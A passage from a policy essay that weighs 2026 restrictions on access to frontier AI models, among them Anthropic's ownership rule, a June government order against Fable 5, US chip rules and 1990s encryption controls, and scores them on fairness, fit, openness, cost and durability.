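- A supplier that wanted commercial advantage would serve the hospital and the hotel chain, and refuse the start-up.

Anthropic's rules exclude both the hotel chain and the start-up, so no single motive easily explains them. Anthropic could defend refusing the hotel chain as harm prevention if it believes Chinese officials could take over any Chinese company's account. The June 2026 order is harder to explain because it cut off the hospital, which all three suppliers would have served. Either officials wanted nobody to have the models until the safeguards improved, or the legal power they used did not suit their aim.

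A restriction can be both principled and strategic, since a government could pursue national advantage through a published rule that it applies consistently. US export law counts technological leadership as part of national security, so American officials can pursue that aim openly. Outsiders can check whether a restriction fits its stated reason, but not officials' private motives.

### Five tests

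Five tests help with that check:

1. **Equal treatment.** If an ability is dangerous, the restriction should cover every model that has it.
2. **Fit.** The dividing line, whether nationality, ownership or conduct, should separate risky users from the rest.
3. **Openness.** Published criteria and a way to challenge decisions make favouritism harder.
4. **Cost.** A party that loses money by restricting access has less reason to exaggerate the danger.
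5. **Durability.** A danger does not shrink because a trade deal is near or a company has improved its relations with officials, so a safety rule should survive both.

| Restriction | Equal treatment | Fit | Openness | Cost to the restricting party | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Yes, across its own models | Partial: covers hotels as well as defence firms | Published, but Anthropic decides | Several hundred million dollars | Yes, so far |
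| AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly: one threshold for all developers | Partial: trusted Spain but not Poland | Published, without reasons for each country | Little: suppliers would have paid | No: the next administration dropped it |
| US affiliates rule | Not based on capability | Good: followed listed organisations | Published | Little: exporters paid | No: suspended in a trade truce |
| June 2026 order | No: GPT-5.5 stayed available | Poor: covered allies and Anthropic's staff | No | Little: Anthropic and its customers paid | Unclear: lifted after talks and a new safeguard |
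| GPT-5.6 limited release | Partial: similar caution, gentler method | Unknown | No | Little for the government, more for OpenAI | Unclear: ended after 13 days |
| November 2026 chip rule | Partial: H200s may still go to China | Partial: exempts US companies in five countries | Published, with comments after it took effect | Little: exporters pay | Too early to tell |
| China's draft controls | Partial: lighter for open releases | Good for malicious code, poor for solar panels | Published for comment | Little: Chinese exporters would pay | Too early to tell |

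### The hard entries

The June order's result on equal treatment needs some qualification. GPT-5.5 stayed available although it could find the same flaws, and R Street argues that a control grounded in national security would apply across the industry. In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, writes that the New York Times found that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities.

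But two weeks after the order, the administration also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which stayed restricted for eight days after Fable 5 returned to the public. Officials were therefore not simply protecting OpenAI from a competitor. The main difference was that Anthropic received a legal order with penalties, while OpenAI received a request.

The cost test is of little use for judging governments, which rarely lose money on the sales they forbid. It is also weaker evidence about Anthropic than it first appears, because refusing a sale may bring a commercial benefit later by helping the company attract scarce researchers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for responsible practices.

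The US government's affiliates rule fails most clearly on durability, because the government suspended it in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths. The November chip rule has been more durable so far. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, the Commerce Department issued the rule days before President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The administration could have waited until after the summit to avoid friction there.

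Officials can also stop enforcing a rule without repealing it. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security. The department also delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its list on November 23, after the case had become public. If the reports are accurate, a company's commercial interest delayed a measure that the government justified on security grounds.

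The June order's durability is unclear because Anthropic gave the government both a technical repair and several promises. The repair is a good reason to let Fable 5 return, but it does less to explain why the department released Mythos 5 from the controls on the same day, since partners use that model with fewer safeguards.

### Amodei's case for denying rivals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, openly argues for national advantage as well as for preventing harm. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the June order, he predicts that AI could amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. A government could assign millions of these experts to weapons, intelligence or military strategy. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

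Amodei therefore wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the group's standards. He rejects treating AI as an ordinary export that a country should spread as widely as possible. Anthropic takes a slightly different position in its scenarios for 2028, where democracies win partly by denying China computing power and partly by leading in the worldwide distribution of AI.

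In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei added a safety argument for keeping a lead. He wants developers to slow down to have time to test and control their models. A country can spend six months on safety and still lead if it is twelve months ahead, but not if it is only three months ahead.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed from 12–14 months to only two or three while the United States was tightening its chip controls. This does not prove that the controls failed, because China might have caught up even faster without them. But if the estimate is right, it is a problem for this plan, because the United States has little lead left to give up for the sake of caution.

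Rhodium Group estimates what stricter enforcement could do by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad, under two scenarios. In the first, the US government lets Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies. In the second, it shuts down smuggling and unregulated rental and withdraws licences for H200 sales to China.

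| China's own chip production by 2030 | US advantage if Washington makes deals | US advantage if it enforces strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

Strict controls therefore help much more if China's chipmakers struggle. Amodei's opponents think controls push those chipmakers to succeed, which would move the outcome from the first row towards the second. Wessner (2026) takes a middle view in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment at home.

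A more basic reply is that Amodei has not shown why a lead would be decisive. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but questions how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when energy, factories, logistics and allies also matter. He also points out that if AI is powerful enough to outweigh all of these, the country that builds it may not be able to control it. These objections weaken the case for denying access regardless of the consequences. They apply much less to keeping the best hacking models from a hostile intelligence service, because the case for doing so does not depend on AI deciding the balance of power.

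### A legal power to block unsafe models

Amodei's other main proposal would apply to Americans and foreigners alike. A qualified third party would test large models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model if the results showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compares this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

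Under such a law, the government would have needed a recognised evaluator's findings in the June dispute, rather than the report it had from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. A block would have covered everyone, so the hospital in Toronto would have been treated like one in Chicago. The law would also have given officials a clear power that they lacked. The Atlantic Council (2026) warns in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* that, in the meantime, American developers have to expect that officials can suspend their most important products with little notice.

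The main weakness of a legal power is that a hostile administration could misuse it too. Amodei wants protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but his essay does not describe them. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, is more specific, listing a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check. These would make abuse easier to prove, though a company might still lose weeks of sales before winning a challenge.

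### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when a company or industry bends regulation to its own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing it through fear-mongering. He was describing a mechanism familiar from other industries, in which a large company benefits from rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. A large company that persuades the public that AI is dangerous may get such rules. A safety test that costs $20 million, for example, is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing but could ruin a start-up.

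People who have little else in common with Sacks make the same accusation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. A slowdown would benefit the leading company. Karpf reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Their agreement could mean that the danger is obvious even to rivals, or that all the leading companies would profit from a slower race.

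Amodei acknowledges the accusation and replies that Anthropic has tried to put caution before profit. His testing proposal covers only models above a threshold of computing power, so it would exempt most start-ups and apply to Anthropic from the start. That is a good answer to the claim that he wants to crush small companies, but it does not fully answer Karpf, because Amodei also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would leave today's leaders in place.

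Sacks also defended the June order, saying the administration had acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware. In a post quoted by Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, he argued that a company that had always put safety first had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". This standard is reasonable, since a company that asks for trust because it takes risks seriously should respond quickly when a credible partner reports a risk.

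Sacks's two arguments are hard to reconcile. If Anthropic had exaggerated the dangers of AI to win favourable rules, its warnings about Mythos were poor evidence that a bypass of Fable 5 was an emergency. Sacks would need other evidence, and the government never published any. In its best reply, quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by every frontier developer, since any model might have a narrow jailbreak. Officials could answer that their standard covered only jailbreaks in models with Mythos's abilities, which would affect very few products, but they never published a standard.

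### The case for selling widely

Chip companies and some officials favour the market-share argument. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) describes the choice as one between protecting a technology and spreading it until the rest of the world depends on it. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, applied the same reasoning to China. According to Rhodium Group, his side of the debate argues that tighter controls only speed up China's move towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power.

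The Trump administration uses both this argument and its opposite. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its November chip rule, it promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. One way to reconcile the two is to export to some countries and not others. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, Fedasiuk (2026) wants the United States to export computing power to the world, but not to China.

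Huang and others who argue for selling chips to China are counting on it to remain dependent on American suppliers, but Beijing is already trying to end that dependence. Nvidia's profits from chip sales are a reason to want evidence from sources that don't sell chips, though they do not make the argument wrong.

The argument is much stronger for hosted models sold to allies, because the provider can withdraw them after the sale. A government that wants both foreign revenue and lasting influence should therefore prefer renting to selling.

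### Christakis on the order and Europe

Many European politicians called the June order a "kill switch" aimed at them. Christakis argues that it was a security dispute in which the government used the wrong tool. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from all users, including Americans, and officials seemed content when Anthropic later did shut everyone out. A government that wanted to keep the models for its own citizens is unlikely to have begun with that request.

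He then looks for a law that would have let the government stop Americans from using the models, and finds none that would have worked as quickly. Emergency economic powers depend on a foreign threat, so they are poorly suited to banning American users. The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders first, which is of little use for recalling a product. No agency can recall software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug. That left export control law, which restricts access by foreigners, and on this view that is why the order singled them out.

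Christakis also criticises where the restriction drew the line, because it left American criminals free to use the models while shutting out French and British defenders of critical infrastructure. A former US official quoted by the New York Times called it "absurd" to bar Canadians from a model while allowing advanced chips to go to China. Schneider (2026) draws the same contrast in *Emergency Pod*, a podcast on the dispute. The November chip rule has since narrowed the gap by restricting rentals to Chinese companies, but officials can still approve H200 sales to China.

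The best reply to Christakis is that when the Commerce Department chose its first trusted partners two weeks later, on June 26, it chose only US institutions. Officials may have done this for convenience, since they could check American organisations more quickly, and the choice mattered for only four days before the department lifted the controls. But export law cannot explain the choice, because a licence can also go to a foreign bank or government.

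Later American policy towards allies also involved bargaining. Axios describes the restrictions as part of a transactional approach in which partners must help the United States win the AI race. In late June, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for AI, while still waiting for access to the best models. The European Commission replied that its laws were "not up for negotiation". Christakis is probably right that the United States did not aim the June order at Europe, but it could still use the resulting uncertainty in later talks.

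### Whether ad hoc controls help China

The Peterson Institute's "Fable of the Mythos Saga" argues that ad hoc controls like the June order help China. When the government stops a model without warning or published criteria, foreign buyers cannot predict whether it will stop the next one, so a Chinese open-weight model looks like the safer choice. On this view, the damage comes mainly from unpredictability and can outlast a brief order.

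Chinese companies did benefit in the short term. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026) reports that Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48 per cent when it released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 within days of the order, and that Chinese state media contrasted Beijing's openness with Washington's restrictions. R Street's *Model Panic* adds that the shutdown undermined the administration's own aim of having the world adopt American AI. In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser go further and argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. They would rather see the United States regulate AI at home.

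This evidence shows that investors and propagandists expected China to gain, but it does not show that customers switched. Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, and its shares might have risen on a strong release anyway. A government can also reply that it cannot wait for rulemaking in an emergency. If Amazon had found a way to unlock a dangerous weapon, an 18-day interruption would have been a minor harm by comparison.

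That reply justifies acting quickly more than it justifies secrecy afterwards. The government could have cut off access on a Friday night and published its reasons the following week, with any dangerous technical details removed. Foreign customers would then have had some basis for judging whether they might be cut off again.

### Chinese views and how AI becomes a security issue

China's government considers the American restrictions a bid for dominance. After Amodei's September essay, its commerce ministry called the text further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. This treated a private company's essay as if it were American policy. The state-run newspaper Global Times also quoted three Chinese researchers with more specific criticisms:

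- Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, noted that Amodei wants China's cooperation in slowing AI while restricting its chips, computing power and models.
- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.
- Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

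Xiang identifies a real difficulty, which is that China has little reason to slow down under an agreement that would keep it permanently behind. Amodei would answer that an unrestricted China would have even less reason to negotiate, but neither claim has much evidence behind it. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) accuses Americans of hypocrisy for calling Chinese technology dangerous in speeches and then using it in business. This accusation is weaker, because the politicians who give the speeches are mostly not the people who use the models in business. Beijing's own draft export controls also make it harder for Chinese officials to object to such controls in principle.

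Liu's observation is close to securitisation, a well-known theory in international relations that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security* (1998). In this theory, someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival. If the relevant audience accepts this, the government can take exceptional measures that it could not otherwise justify, and fewer people take part in the decision. The theory explains how an issue comes to count as a security matter, but it does not settle whether the threat is real.

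The June order fits this pattern fairly well. Anthropic first described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and officials accepted that. When Amazon reported a bypass, a small group imposed controls within a day, without public evidence or debate. Anthropic then objected to the process, though its own warnings had helped make it possible.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention but objects that a few people now decide who may use the models, on terms that outsiders cannot see. It contrasts the classified threshold in Trump's June 2 executive order with Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, which set out publicly when officials can demand information and evaluate a model. The EU therefore shows that a government can examine powerful models for safety without keeping the basis for doing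 so secret.

RUSI also warns that the government could capture the companies, the reverse of what Sacks described. Without common standards, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone, and officials can shape what it sells. A company that has just been put on a national-security blacklist, as Anthropic had been, will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. But RUSI notes that being a trusted partner of the US government may also help a developer win contracts and keep competitors out. National and commercial advantage can then become very hard to separate, because the company gains by serving the government's aims.

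Chinese state operators had already used Claude for espionage in 2025, but officials did not show that Fable 5 in particular had made such attacks easier. This is a better criticism than the conclusion some critics draw that the threat is imaginary, which goes too far given the espionage. CEPA, for example, argues that missiles and chemical weapons have done real damage, whereas nobody can point to anything comparable for AI.

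### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried to restrict foreign access to software before. In the 1990s it classed strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, as a munition. As Christakis notes, Americans could use it freely at home while companies needed permission to send it abroad. Software companies therefore often sold foreigners a weaker version with a 40-bit key and Americans one with a 128-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try:

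2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶

The American version had about 300 million billion billion times as many possible keys as the export version. By the middle of the decade, researchers with ordinary computers could break the export version in about a week.

The controls did not stop encryption from spreading abroad. Federal investigators pursued the programmer Phil Zimmermann after his free encryption program spread overseas, but closed the case in 1996 without charges. His supporters legally avoided the rules by printing the program's source code as a book, which the controls did not cover, and scanning it back into a computer overseas. According to Cody's *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), the Clinton administration had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's controls by 1996, once it was clear that nobody could contain published mathematics. In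 2000 the administration allowed companies to export most retail encryption of any strength after a review.

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, generalises from this kind of experience, arguing that controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than controls on physical goods. Cody concludes that control becomes unfeasible once a government tries to apply it to code rather than chips or machines.

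That conclusion fits open-weight models well, but not hosted ones. Strong encryption was based on published mathematics, and a single programmer could write software for it that ran on any home computer. A model like Fable 5 is very expensive to train and needs a data centre to run. A control on a hosted model can therefore work within hours, as the June order did, and it loses its effect only as other suppliers catch up. GPT-5.5 was already on the market, so the June order was less effective from the start.

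The stakes also differ. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and the spread of strong encryption made online shopping and banking safer. The failure of the controls therefore did more good than harm for most people, though it made some investigations harder. A model that can break into networks without human help is useful to both attackers and defenders, so a government cannot assume that failed controls on such a model would also do more good than harm.

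A later attempt to control hacking software is a closer comparison. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, added software for breaking into computers to its list. Cody explains that the definitions were so vague that they also covered legitimate security testing. Researchers and companies protested, and the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule. In 2021 it adopted a narrower version with exceptions for defensive work such as reporting flaws, and that version is still in force. So controls on software can last if they target a specific dangerous use and exempt defensive work. Officials who want to control AI's hacking abilities would have to draw the same distinction for models that can be used for both attack and defense, even though a request to find a bug may be the first sign of an attack.
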